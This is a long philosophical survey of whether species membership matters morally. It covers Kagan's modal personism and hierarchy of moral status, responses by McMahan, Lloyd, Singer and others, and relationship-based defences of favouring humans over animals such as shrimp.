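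He suspects that people like the argument because it raises the status of vulnerable humans, so he tries a case in which it would lower someone's status. Suppose that all humans have original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God made one woman without the sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. A just God would surely judge her as she is and not as a typical human. A defender could fairly reply that punishment has to depend on what the individual deserves, while protection might follow other rules. But the defender would still need to explain why membership of a kind should only ever raise an individual's status.

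### Scanlon and Kittay on severe disability

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Some humans will never be able to consider or reject a principle. In passages that McMahan quotes, Scanlon gives two reasons for protecting them. First, he uses the kind argument, holding that the beings we can wrong include at least all those "of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes", meaning attitudes such as belief and intention, which respond to reasons. Second, he says that our relation to anyone "of human born" is a strong reason for giving them the same status as other humans.

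Our sharing a species with severely impaired humans gives the Martian no reason of his own to treat them well. At most, McMahan points out, he might have to do so out of respect for human persons in general, who are specially related to them, much as we take care with other people's pets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* lists status by "courtesy" or "proxy" as a possible way to include people whose own attributes would not qualify them. Parents who insist that their disabled daughter is anyone's equal are claiming more for her than status by courtesy.

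Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, has argued for the moral equality of all humans over several decades. Her presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association asked why and how we should give ethical status to all humans regardless of their intrinsic traits, according to the Blog of the APA's *Eastern APA 2017 Whence Moral Personhood* (2017). *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies*, an article on her long dispute with McMahan, describes her view of humanity as relational. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay started from the fact that everyone is some mother's child and began life dependent on someone's care. On her view, a person's worth comes from their place in such relationships rather than from their abilities.

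According to McMahan, Kittay also suggests that we can never be certain that a particular human has only an animal's cognitive capacities. He answers that some infants are born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, while most humans have greater cognitive capacities than any ape, and it would be surprising if no human brain developed to a point in between. He is probably right that such people exist, but Kittay's doubt is still a good reason not to trust doctors or philosophers to identify them.

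Her approach secures an equality among humans that doesn't depend on their cognitive abilities. As a defence of human priority, it has two problems. The first is that Horta's point about humans whom nobody cares for applies here too, and maternal relationships aren't unique to humans, since piglets also have mothers. Kittay could reply that an abandoned human is still the sort of being who belongs in human relationships, but this reply relies on the kind argument and shares its difficulties. The bigger problem is that equality among humans doesn't imply superiority over animals. We can give a disabled girl the same status as her surgeon without giving a pig a lower one. Martinič, who examines Kittay's response to the exclusion of people with cognitive disabilities, favours an approach that values the well-being of all living beings and challenges moral hierarchies.

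McMahan considers whether loyalty to the species is worth encouraging anyway because it protects people who cannot protect themselves. He thinks it also leads people to treat animals' interests as insignificant, and that the animals who suffer as a result far outnumber the severely impaired humans who benefit.

### Human nature and the foundations of ethics

Kieran Setiya, in *Humanism* (2018), ties the moral importance of being human to where ethics comes from. If moral requirements apply to rational beings as such, as Kant thought, it would be odd for species to matter, since a rational Martian is as rational as we are. The alternative is that standards for how humans should live depend on human nature, somewhat as standards for a healthy wolf depend on what wolves are like. In that case, we don't have to justify our concern for humans to every possible rational being. If caring about people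 as fellow humans, whatever their abilities, is part of living well as a human, each of us has reason to do it.

Treating human nature as the standard could give human priority a firmer basis than Williams gave it. On his theory of reasons, a woman who deliberates well and finds no loyalty to humanity in herself has not overlooked anything, but she may be making a mistake if human nature sets the standard. The view also doesn't need to credit severely disabled people with capacities they lack, because they are as human as anyone.

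It is hard to say what human nature requires. If it is just the way people tend to behave, it includes suspicion of strangers and cruelty to rivals, which nobody should adopt as standards. If only its better parts count, we need some way of telling which parts those are. Singer's readers will say that pity for any suffering creature is one of them and that indifference to animals is not. So an ethics based on human nature needs a further argument to show that humans come first. Such an ethics could require us to care about every human and just as much about a pig's pain.

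### A chimpanzee with human abilities

A chimpanzee that gains human abilities is a test case for all these views. Ross (2020), in *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, discusses "Superchimp", whom McMahan used to argue against the idea that a creature is unfortunate when its life falls below what is normal for its species. Suppose gene therapy gives a chimpanzee called Clara the mind of an ordinary adult human. She talks, keeps promises and worries about her old age. Daniel is a man whose abilities have never exceeded an ordinary chimpanzee's. A laboratory wants to perform a procedure on one of them, and it would hurt either of them equally.

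Clara has a higher status than Daniel on a hierarchy of capacities such as Kagan's. Steinbock would probably agree, since she says that chimpanzees who have learned a language might be capable of acting for moral reasons. Daniel would receive only the special care she recommends.

Cohen's argument, as he states it, instead implies that Clara has no rights, because she belongs to a kind that lacks free moral judgement. This holds even if she explains to the researchers exactly why the experiment would be unjust, which is very hard to believe. As McMahan says, most people would recognise that a self-conscious, autonomous animal had a higher status than other animals, perhaps as high as a human person's.

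Cohen could keep the argument that includes all humans and drop the one that excludes animals. An individual would then have full status if either it or its kind had the capacity. *Understanding Speciesism*, a symposium paper defending the ordinary belief in human equality, takes a similar position without relying on capacities. On its account, being human is enough for full membership of the moral community but isn't necessary. People who enjoy stories about aliens accept that it isn't necessary when they imagine some of the aliens as moral equals. Clara and Daniel would both have full status, so the laboratory would have to leave both alone.

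I think this is the most plausible form of the species view, but on Cohen's version Daniel's status still depends on what other humans can do. Suppose the therapy spreads until most chimpanzees can reason morally. If a kind's nature is whatever is usual among its members, an untreated chimpanzee gains full status although nothing about her has changed. Nobis mentions the reverse case, a world like *Planet of the Apes* where humans have the minds of apes and, on Cohen's view, no rights. A defender who denies that the majority determines a kind's nature has to explain what does determine it.

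Clara's case is also a problem for the suggestion that species sets the standard for impairment. If a head injury took away her new abilities, she would be a normal chimpanzee again, yet she would have suffered a terrible loss. An ethics based on human nature must instead explain how Clara herself should act. Human nature does not set standards for chimpanzees, so she may have no reason to put Daniel before an ordinary chimpanzee.

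Ross argues against the defences of speciesism he examines but still finds it hard to give up the intuition that experimenting on someone like Daniel is worse than experimenting on an animal with similar abilities. To explain why, he appeals to generics, which are statements we accept despite exceptions, such as "dogs have four legs" or "humans are persons". If accepting the generic about humans is what makes Daniel seem to share other people's status, the intuition could persist after much reflection without giving anyone a reason to favour him.

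### Rights by species in law

In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2025), a legal scholar at Cambridge, argues that the law should assign fundamental rights by species. He thinks that tying rights to individual capacities would endanger vulnerable humans. Similarly, most democracies let adult citizens vote without testing their political judgement, partly because the tests would be insulting and open to abuse. Fasel also thinks that reserving rights for humans ignores the many animals with similar interests, so he would give animals rights too, according to their species.

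Fasel's approach is not a defence of human priority, and he denies that it involves putting humans first. He calls it a practical solution rather than a theoretical one, and Sutherland's (2026) review of his book is aptly titled *Legal Pragmatism for Animals*. Fasel wants to persuade people who fear that animal rights would water down human rights. In *More Equal Than Others*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name, he says that legislators could apply the approach so that human interests trump animal interests, but need not. He imagines a society that gives chickens a right to family life and denies it to tigers, because tigers are solitary and have no interest in it.

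The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane takes a competing approach, holding that all sentient beings have equal moral worth. He responds to Fasel's book in *In defence of sentient rights* (2026). Fasel finds Cochrane's theory attractive and does not try to refute it, but he doubts that it will persuade people who worry about human rights. He says that, on this theory, the life of a mentally complex animal could take priority over that of a less complex human, as Clara's might over Daniel's, and that critics of animal rights would find this unacceptable. A rule about species can be useful even if species has no moral importance in itself, but someone who wants the rule to favour humans still has to find the moral argument elsewhere.

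Fasel's criteria for choosing species are merit, which includes sentience and complex interests, and feasibility. Octopuses do well on both, because they have complex interests and few humans have a stake in using them. Farmed shrimp would presumably do worse on feasibility, since a large industry depends on them, but that is not evidence of how much their suffering matters.

### Insects and the difference between weight and rights

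Steinbock treats humans' higher moral status as extra weight for their interests, and she sets no limit on how far animal interests can add up. If shrimp are sentient, their interests count for less on her view, but those of enough shrimp would still outweigh human interests.

*Understanding Speciesism* defines speciesism as the view that being human is reason enough to treat someone as we would like others to treat us. This definition leaves open whether we have reasons, apart from human well-being, to protect animals, and it doesn't specify how much weight humans should get relative to animals. Someone could therefore accept that every human has full moral status and still spend a budget on insects rather than humans if there were enough insects. Kittay's case for the equal worth of disabled people is also compatible with this position.

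Scanlon gives humans a different kind of protection from animals. McMahan reads him as saying that we can harm animals but cannot wrong them. Scanlon is more cautious in the sentence McMahan quotes, claiming only that the beings we can wrong include "at least" those of the relevant kind. But if shrimp are not among the beings we can wrong, a trillion of them have no more standing to reject a principle than one does. Their pain could still give us other kinds of reasons, and we would need to know how those reasons compare with what we owe to people.

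Cohen states most clearly that humans have a different kind of protection, not just more moral weight. He describes rights as trump cards that override interest and advantage, and he says that researchers may experiment on humans only with their consent. On his view, animals have no rights and no number of them adds up to a right, so the number of shrimp saved by the results could not justify a lethal experiment on an unwilling man.

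Cohen also rejects giving animals' pain equal weight. He argues that if a rodent's pain counted equally with a human's, either humans would have no rights or rodents would have all the rights humans have. This doesn't follow, because a person could count the two pains equally and still think that only humans have a right to refuse to take part in an experiment, since only humans can give or withhold consent. Cohen adds that critics who give up speciesism must protect fish and crustaceans with equal vigour, at great sacrifice to humans, and he takes this to refute them. But his strong rejection of that conclusion doesn't establish how much a shrimp's pain counts.

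Cohen needs an answer to that question because rights against being used don't settle most choices about whom to help. Suppose a donor can pay for hip replacements or for a campaign to make the slaughter of shrimp less painful. The patients have a right not to be experimented on without their consent, but they probably have no right to this donor's money. She violates nobody's rights either way, and Cohen's rule against using people gives her no reason to ignore how many shrimp there are.

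## Modal personism and degrees of moral status

On Carl Cohen's version of the species view, Daniel, the severely impaired man in the laboratory, has rights because of what other humans can do. Shelly Kagan appeals instead to a fact about Daniel himself. Daniel is not a person in the philosophical sense, because he lacks self-awareness and rational agency. But he could have been one if his brain had developed normally, while an ordinary chimpanzee with the same abilities could not have been. Kagan thinks this difference may give Daniel a higher status than the chimpanzee. He calls the view modal personism because philosophers use "modal" for facts about what could or must be the case.

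Kagan (2015), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, argues that most people are not speciesists and that modal personism is closer to what they believe. He had long found Singer's attack on speciesism compelling, but began to doubt it while teaching Singer's work. He is "not confident that modal personism can be adequately defended" and claims only that it deserves further consideration.

### Superman, Daniel and the dog

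The philosopher Roger Crisp heard Kagan's original lecture and discussed it in a blog post, *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*. One of Kagan's examples was Superman. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species, so Kagan infers that people give a higher status to persons, whatever their species.

If only actual persons had this higher status, Daniel would rank equally with the chimpanzee, which most people find hard to accept. Modal personism therefore adds that if two non-persons have comparable capacities, the one that could have been a person counts for more. The same pain then matters more in Daniel than in the chimpanzee, even if he has no more to lose. An ordinary dog also ranks below Daniel, while Superman ranks with human adults. Kagan allows that a non-person with much greater mental capacities than a modal person might count for more, so a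 clever ape could outrank a human with almost no mental life.

Modal personism differs from the species views in the laboratory case. Clara, the chimpanzee with an adult human's mind, is a person and has full status, whereas under Cohen's argument she has no rights. Daniel counts for more than an ordinary chimpanzee but less than Clara, so it would be worse to perform the painful procedure on her than on him. If being human were sufficient but not necessary for full status, she and Daniel would be equal.

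The views also disagree about any human who could not have been a person. This would be true of a girl who never had the genes needed to build a brain capable of rational thought, if a child conceived with those genes would have been someone else. According to McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would produce a different child. But if it would, Kagan's reaction is that the girl has no higher status than an animal with similar capacities. A defender of species membership would give her the same status as any other human.

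Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, gives a case where modal personism does better than the view that moral status depends on what is typical of a species. A scientist edits human genes so that humanity splits into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who are otherwise just like us. By coincidence, every A-human in the next generation is born with a severe cognitive impairment, along with a few of the B-humans. The species-based view gives the impaired A-humans a lower status than the impaired B-humans. Modal personism avoids this result because everyone in both groups could have been a person if the mutation that caused the impairment had not occurred.

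The Superman example is weaker evidence about what people believe because, as a reader of Crisp's post pointed out, Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like a human. Crisp agreed that people are speciesists, though he thinks some of them are also personists. A better test would be a rational alien that looked like a giant spider. Many people would probably recoil at first, then change their minds once the alien told them about her children and her work. This would support Kagan's claim as an account of what people accept on reflection, but not of how they first react.

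### Singer's reply

Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misunderstood both his argument and the principle of equal consideration. Part of the dispute is about what makes two interests similar. Jaquet, in *What’s Wrong with Speciesism*, a paper with the same title as Kagan's, presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma. If two interests are similar when they contribute equally to the well-being of those who have them, the principle seems to have counterexamples. Kagan imagines two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and one serving a just sentence for a horrible crime, and suggests that the innocent prisoner's pain may deserve more weight. If interests are similar only when they are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle avoids such counterexamples but no longer rules out giving humans priority, because the dispute is about whether it is morally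 relevant that an interest belongs to a human.

Singer accepts the first reading and says that equal consideration can justify punishing the guilty, chiefly because punishment deters future crimes. Jaquet, who also thinks speciesism is wrong, finds this irrelevant. Kagan suggested that deserved suffering matters less, and someone could believe this without thinking punishment does any good. Jaquet adds that many people give extra weight to the interests of those who are worse off.

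Jaquet is right that a person can reject equal consideration without being confused. Guilt and need are familiar reasons for treating equal interests differently, but it is much less obvious that the lost possibility of becoming rational is also such a reason.

Singer also says the view is not new. He describes it as giving extra weight to members of a species whose typical adults are persons, and says natural law ethicists have long defended this position and their critics have written extensively about it. His description fits Cohen's view better than Kagan's. For Kagan, belonging to such a species matters because it normally means the individual could have been a person, so it gives no extra weight to the girl with the essential genetic impairment.

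### From standing to hierarchy

Kagan made modal personism part of a more general theory in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). Ouyang (2024) explains in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that, on this theory, either sentience or agency gives a being moral standing. Sentience counts because a being that feels pleasure and pain can fare better or worse. Agency means having preferences, perhaps very simple ones, about how one's life should go, and Kagan thinks that a being with a will of its own deserves some respect for it. At its most developed, agency includes autonomy, the ability to make and follow a plan for one's own life.

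These capacities come in degrees. Kagan argues that, unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of them to count for more. A being's status can also rise if it has potential capacities, which it may develop later, or modal capacities, which it could have had by now but lacks. But neither kind can give standing to a being that currently lacks both sentience and agency.

A unitarian can reply that hierarchical views count the same capacities twice. Greater capacities already give people larger interests, so we need a further reason to multiply those interests by a higher status. Crisp makes a related objection about pain. He agrees that personhood is relevant to some moral questions, since one can't really be rude to a dog, but he thinks that how bad a pain is depends only on how unpleasant it is. He concludes that personism is as unreasonable as speciesism.

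To show that status does matter, Kagan compares a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and judges that it is more important to relieve the human. Lloyd agrees that we should help the human, but because more of the human's well-being is at stake, since toothache keeps people from their work and friends. Lloyd therefore imagines a woman and a dog who each stub a toe. The woman was doing nothing in particular, neither expected it, and both forget the pain immediately. Here Lloyd thinks that the two pains matter equally, and that if the dog's were slightly worse, we should prevent it instead.

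When Lloyd first described this case to him, Kagan agreed. Kagan later wrote that he was inclined to think the human pain counted for more, but that this intuition was weaker than the one about toothache. His hesitation suggests that much of the toothache intuition comes from what the human stands to lose. Hierarchy could still be true, because status might matter little for trivial harms and a lot for serious ones.

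### The distribution argument

Kagan's main argument for hierarchy is about fairness. Many people care how well-being is distributed as well as how much of it there is. Egalitarians want smaller gaps between individuals, and prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. Others want to bring everyone up to a decent minimum, or to give everyone what they deserve. Philosophers developed these principles with humans in mind, but if all beings with moral standing have the same status, the principles should apply to mice in the same way.

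*Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett 2021) discusses a passage in which Kagan says that people normally have a "tremendously higher level of well-being" than animals. Suppose, for illustration, that a poor woman's life contains 50 units of well-being and a healthy mouse's contains one. A unitarian egalitarian who can give one unit of benefit to either has a reason to give it to the mouse, and will have the same reason next time, because the gap will still be enormous. Unitarian egalitarians would therefore have to spend most of society's resources on mice and other animals. Kagan finds this absurd. He thinks at least one of the distributive principles is probably sound, so he attributes the problem to the assumption of equal status. If mice have a lower status, their claims to a fair share are weaker and we need not transfer these resources to them.

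This problem differs from the one Sebo raised about ants because even a single mouse would have a stronger claim than the woman to the next unit of benefit. The huge number of mice only increases the total benefit they could claim. Classical utilitarians would not have to favour the mouse, because they care about total welfare and not how it is distributed.

The argument has several weak points. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, deny that unitarianism is too demanding. According to Ouyang, they argue that animals are not as badly off as Kagan assumes, and that we don't know how to improve many of their lives. The second point is convincing for now, but it would no longer hold if someone found a cheap way to make wild mice happier.

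Ouyang questions whether we should trust our sense that the conclusion is absurd. An ancient Chinese emperor would have thought it absurd to give most of what he owned to ordinary people, because the powerful tend to confuse what benefits them with what is right. Humans have more power over animals than any emperor had over his subjects, and animals can't correct human views by petitioning or rebelling. Ouyang concludes only that our reluctance to give most of our resources to animals is poor evidence that we shouldn't. Ouyang also notes that Sebo doubts more generally that intuitions should play such a large role in Kagan's reasoning.

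We can partly test for this bias by leaving humans out. Imagine a sanctuary that houses chimpanzees and mice. The chimpanzees have much richer lives, so a unitarian egalitarian would want to spend nearly the sanctuary's whole budget on the mice, even if the chimpanzees would benefit just as much from the money. Many people would probably find this strange too. Self-interest could not explain their reaction, since they would lose nothing, but it might still come from a preference for animals that resemble us.

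Crummett argues that a modified version of Kagan's reasoning also counts against Kagan's own view. A version of the argument might involve people with minds like ours who live happily for a thousand years. They would have much more well-being than we do but, on a hierarchy of psychological capacities, about the same moral status. An egalitarian would want them to give us a large share of what they have. If that is also hard to believe, lower status cannot explain why, and whatever does explain it might also excuse humans from giving nearly everything to mice. Crummett concludes that Kagan cannot consistently use the distribution argument against unitarianism while holding his own view.

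### A few broad levels

If status rises with mental capacity, then it seems that some ordinary adults have a slightly higher status than others. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He would be fairly comfortable with saying that such differences are too small to matter in practice, but he knows that many people would not. He therefore offers another answer, which he calls practical realism. On this approach, moral rules have to suit the agents who will follow them, including their limited knowledge and motivation. People could not reliably sort every creature into one of a hundred levels, so the best rules would probably recognise about six at most. Kagan doesn't claim to know where the divisions lie, but suggests the following levels as an illustration, from highest to lowest:

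- persons
- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

With so few levels, all ordinary human adults would almost certainly be on the same one. Kagan also expects people to assign animals to levels by species or by some broader biological group, because nobody can investigate the mind of every rabbit they meet. Species is useful only as a sign of mental capacity, and we should make exceptions where the sign is clearly wrong. If a golden retriever took a miraculous vitamin and began writing poetry and discussing its plans for next summer, it would have the same status as us.

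Severely impaired humans may be another exception. Kagan doesn't say which level they belong on. Their modal personhood could raise them to the level just below persons. People might also be unable to avoid treating them better than animals with similar minds, which would be a reason for rules that give them a higher status. And because it is hard to tell who falls just short of being a person, the best rules might give even significantly impaired people full status, with exceptions only in the most extreme and unmistakable cases. This is closer to what most people believe than Kagan's theory first appears. But part of the protection would depend on other people's limitations, which may not reassure parents of a disabled child.

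Ouyang argues that practical realism makes status relative to whoever is judging. Suppose an alien can reliably distinguish 100,000 levels of status and sees that Peter's mental capacities are slightly greater than Luka's. The alien's rules give Peter a status of 1.1 and Luka a status of 1, while human rules give both a status of 1. A doctor can save only one of them, and Luka's remaining life contains 1.05 units of well-being to Peter's 1. The doctor should save Luka by human rules, but Peter by the alien's rules, because Peter's weighted total is then 1.1 to Luka's 1.05. Ouyang thinks that the two answers cannot both be true, and adds that the problem of normal variation would return if humans became better at detecting small differences.

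Kagan could answer that the doctor should follow the rules that suit human agents. This would settle what she should do, but it would be an odd reason to think Peter and Luka really are equals, because their equality would then depend on how well other people can tell them apart.

Kagan's theory also allows for beings with a higher moral status than ours. It gives priority to whoever has the most developed mind, so humans would lose their priority if such beings arrived.

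### Who could have been a person?

McMahan thinks Kagan has given the best defence so far of the moral importance of belonging to the human species, but he remains unpersuaded. One of his doubts is about how many humans are modal persons. He believes that each of us is essentially a mind, and so could not exist without the capacity for consciousness. If so, an infant born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness could never have been a person, since there was never a mind that could have become one. Most people with severe impairments also lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious, so the minds that later emerged never had the potential to become persons. If Daniel is one of these people, modal personism gives him no higher status than the chimpanzee.

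McMahan admits that this theory of identity is controversial. If we are human organisms instead, Daniel is a modal person, because the same organism might have developed a normal brain. The protection of many severely disabled people would therefore depend on a difficult question in metaphysics, and it is hard to believe that the answer could change how much Daniel's pain matters.

McMahan also objects to Kagan's original definition of a modal person as someone who could have been a person but can no longer become one. On that definition, an infant born without most of its brain may be a modal person, while a healthy newborn is not, because she can still become a person. Nobody would give the first infant the higher status. Kagan can say that the newborn's greater actual capacities compensate for this, and he mentions that the definition could include potential persons. McMahan thinks it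 should, since still being able to become a person seems at least as important as having lost that possibility.

But this creates another problem, because a fetus late in pregnancy may soon become a person and seems closer to being one than a severely impaired adult is. If their present capacities are similar, the fetus's interests would count for more. A late abortion might then be worse than killing a disabled man whose care had become a burden, a conclusion McMahan expects most people to find very hard to accept.

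Kagan's 2019 theory does include potential capacities, but it also requires actual sentience or agency for moral standing. The infant with no capacity for consciousness therefore has no moral status, whatever else is true of it. This requirement does not help with the comparison between the man and a fetus that is already conscious.

The same requirement answers one of the cases in DeGrazia (2016), *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, in which a mouse suffers brain damage in the womb and never becomes sentient. If a being that could have been a person has some of a person's status, then a being that could have been sentient should have some of a sentient being's status, which seems strange. Kagan's later theory gives the mouse no standing. But it is then harder to see why a lost possibility that counts for nothing on its own can greatly raise a being's status as soon as that being is even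 slightly sentient.

DeGrazia and McMahan both imagine that scientists learn to enhance a dog's brain until the dog becomes a person. DeGrazia argues that the dog would survive the change, just as each of us survived the change from a newborn to a person. Once the technique existed, every normal dog that never received it could have been a person. Dogs would then have a higher status than animals that nobody could enhance this way, and than any humans whose genes ruled out personhood. We might try to exclude dogs because their potential comes from outside them, while a human infant's comes from within, but McMahan thinks this is only a difference of degree, since infants also need a great deal from outside.

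Kagan answers that modal personhood comes in degrees. Lloyd explains that the degree depends on how different the world would have had to be for the individual to be a person. A world in which dogs routinely receive treatment that makes them persons is very unlike ours, so Lloyd's dog Fido is only a very weak modal person. A woman who is severely impaired because of a small genetic change is a strong modal person, provided that she could have existed without the change. Humans therefore have a higher moral status than dogs for now.

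Lloyd then imagines a world in which most puppies receive a treatment that makes them somewhat more intelligent. A dog called Rover misses out because of a mix-up at the vet's. Rover could easily have been a "superdog", so his status is higher than it would be in our world, although his mind is exactly the same. Cohen's argument had a similar result for the untreated chimpanzee, whose status rose when other chimpanzees learned to reason. Kagan can say that Rover himself narrowly missed something, which Cohen could not say about the chimpanzee. But it is still strange that Rover's pain would matter more because vets treated other dogs.

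### Why a lost possibility should matter

All this leaves open why it should matter that someone could have been a person. Kagan hoped to find an explanation that went beyond intuition. Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that there is one.

Kagan suggests, in a passage DeGrazia quotes, that modal personhood might belong to a wider theory of goods that could have existed. How much we should regret that something good didn't happen may depend on how close it came to happening. DeGrazia agrees that this is sometimes true. If his football team loses because the last kick hits the post, he regrets it more than if the ball had missed by several yards. But the team still gets no points, even if the kicker would normally have scored. Similarly, we might deeply regret that an accident prevented a child from becoming a person without thinking that she has any of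 a person's status.

Lloyd considers a different explanation, based on luck. It may seem wrong that an accident in the womb could take away most of someone's moral status. Modal personism reduces this loss by giving extra weight to those who narrowly missed becoming persons. But Lloyd doubts that a narrow miss is morally worse than a distant one. He compares two poor children, one whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came closer to being rich, but we have no more reason to help her, since both are poor through no fault of their own.

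The appeal to luck is also one-sided. If a genetic fluke gives a dog the mind of an ordinary human, both Kagan and Lloyd think the dog should have the status that goes with that mind. Good luck can therefore raise an individual's status dramatically, and Lloyd asks why bad luck should not be able to lower it just as much.

He suspects that near misses seem worse mainly because of how they feel. An office worker who was out buying coffee when Bill Gates came in handing out $100 bills would be more annoyed than if Gates had never visited. If she didn't mind, she would be no worse off than in an ordinary week. Daniel presumably doesn't mind missing out on personhood, because he cannot form the thought. His parents may feel the loss every day, which gives them a reason to care for him as their son but doesn't show that he matters more in himself.

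Smolkin (2017), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, is more sympathetic. Smolkin rejects Kagan's account of what makes something a mere prejudice and his argument that most people are not speciesists, but tries to give modal personism a better motivation. Smolkin then defends what seems to be its best version against several problems and raises others that look harder to solve.

Lloyd thinks every defender of hierarchy faces a dilemma. If status depends on actual capacities, some humans will have a status close to that of cows. If it depends on something more remote, such as the typical abilities of a species or the abilities an individual could have had, it is hard to explain why that should matter so much. Kagan partly accepts the first result, and says most of us would find it difficult at first to believe that severely impaired humans count for less. He still prefers his view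 because he finds the alternatives, including unitarianism, even less plausible. That would be a respectable conclusion to reach by reflective equilibrium, but it relies heavily on the distribution argument and on intuitions about cases in which humans usually have more to lose.

### What the ranking leaves open

Modal personism ranks individuals by moral status but does not determine how much more one individual's pain counts than another's. It implies that Daniel's pain counts for more than the equal pain of a chimpanzee, and that an ordinary adult's counts for more than either. A shrimp is not a person, and could have been one only in a world so different from ours that the possibility adds almost nothing to its status. But modal personism is compatible with a person's pain counting twice as much as a shrimp's or a billion times as much.

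Kagan's wider theory narrows the range only a little. He puts insects on the lowest level and is unsure whether flies are sentient, but he doesn't say how much less each level counts than the one above it. He mentions values such as 1, 0.9 and 0.8 only to illustrate what a system with many levels might look like. He insists that animals count for far more than people usually acknowledge. That would be hard to reconcile with a negligible weight for pigs or hens, but it is weaker evidence about shrimp, which he does not place on any level.

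Accepting a hierarchy of moral status also leaves open whether persons and animals differ only in how much their interests count. Kagan mentions a possible view on which persons have rights and we should treat animals in whatever way has the best consequences, though he thinks it unlikely to be correct. Two modal personists could therefore agree about Superman, Daniel and the dog and still disagree about the donor who must choose between hip replacements and less painful slaughter for shrimp. If one gave a shrimp's pain a hundredth of the weight of an equal human pain and the other gave it a billionth, they might recommend opposite donations.

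## Partiality based on relationships and shared projects

A donor choosing whether to fund hip replacements or less painful slaughter for shrimp could deny that any being has higher moral status than another and still give to the patients. She could say her tie to them, like a mother's tie to her daughter, gives her a reason to favour them.

In her Harvard doctoral dissertation, *The Human Factor*, Goodyer (2024) applies this model to humans and animals. She defends the common belief that people may favour human interests over those of other animals. She rejects both the view that this is a prejudice akin to racism and the view that humans' higher moral status justifies it. She argues that humans may favour one another while holding that all animals, including humans, are equally morally considerable, just as parents may favour their own children while affirming that all children are morally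 equal.

One advantage of this defence is that it doesn't have to find a capacity that every human has and every animal lacks. It can also explain why people might favour Daniel, the severely impaired man in the laboratory, without ranking him above a chimpanzee. But Goodyer concludes only that people may favour humans, so a donor who chose the shrimp would do nothing wrong. She also treats all animals as equally deserving of moral consideration, so her defence gives anyone without a special tie to humans no grounds for discounting a shrimp's pain.

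Partiality towards others depends on what Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, calls a special personal relation. Mothers and daughters have such a relation, but most humans have never met, so a defender of Goodyer's view has to explain what relation they have to one another.

### Nozick's two suggestions

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar proposal in 1983, when he reviewed Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* for the *New York Times Book Review*. Milburn notes in *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan* (2018) that Nozick was a vegetarian and had argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other Americans should be too. But Nozick thought that Regan went too far in giving animals rights, and he did not accept that defenders of human priority bore the burden of proof. He said that hardly anyone had tried to work out a theory of why species membership matters,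 so the lack of one showed little.

Nozick speculated that members of any species may give one another more weight than a neutral view would. On this principle, being human calls for special respect only from other humans, and a Martian would be equally justified in putting Martians first. The principle doesn't rank humans above other species, but it also doesn't explain why the permission should attach to species and not to a larger group, such as primates or mammals.

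Nozick also suggested that we see all humans, including those with severe impairments, as part of a history of human civilisation, achievement and family life, and that we see animals against a different background. He thought the moral difference might lie in the total contrast between these "two rich tapestries" rather than in any single difference. He worried that scoundrels could defend themselves in the same way, by claiming that some differences are too large and complicated to state. This is a serious worry, since a slaveholder could have made that claim about the differences between his own family's history and that of the people he owned.

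Nozick concluded that until philosophers can assess such contexts morally, nobody will take their more startling conclusions seriously. Milburn calls this curiously non-normative. It is a prediction about what people will believe, and they might be wrong. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer later used the lack of a theory as an argument against Nozick. They argued that by 2014 philosophers had had three more decades to find a convincing reason for favouring humans, and that their failure suggested there wasn't one. That failure is some evidence, but philosophers also still disagree about why parents may favour their children, and few people conclude that parents may not.

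### What connects one human to another

Niko Kolodny offers a way to test the proposed ties in two 2010 papers that share the main title *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* He thinks that our reasons to respond to a whole relationship resemble, or "resonate" with, our reasons to respond to the events that make it up. If someone helps you through an illness, you have a reason to be grateful. If the two of you have helped and confided in each other for twenty years, that history gives you a reason for the larger and more lasting concern of a friend. Years of bullying call for a different response, because each incident did. The account can extend to people who have never dealt with each other but have lived through the same important events, such as two survivors of a siege.

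Shared biology does badly on this test. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan gives the tie between members of a species little weight because it isn't close or personal, as parenthood is. It also isn't based on shared values, as membership of a culture is, because the most severely impaired humans cannot share other people's values any more than animals can. What remains is shared ancestry, shared genes or the ability to interbreed, depending on how we define a species. McMahan finds it hard to see how this could matter in itself, and notes that people widely regard shared membership of the animal kingdom as morally insignificant.

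Kolodny's account supports him here, because having similar genes is not a kindness, a hardship or anything else that calls for a response. Some people do care deeply about biological ties, such as adopted children who search for their birth parents. But kinship weakens gradually. A stranger is a distant cousin, a chimpanzee a much more distant one, and a shrimp more distant still. The boundary around our species looks sharp partly because our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, have died out.

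Several philosophers think that McMahan has described the tie too narrowly. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, a review of McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing*, argues that there are more plausible ways to understand the relevance of species membership than McMahan allows. *Slandering Speciesism* objects that most theorists mention the moral brotherhood of man only to dismiss it with derision. Qi, in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, treats sharing a species as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as bravery does. Qi argues that the relation creates special obligations between humans, but that these do not always justify giving human interests more weight than comparable animal interests.

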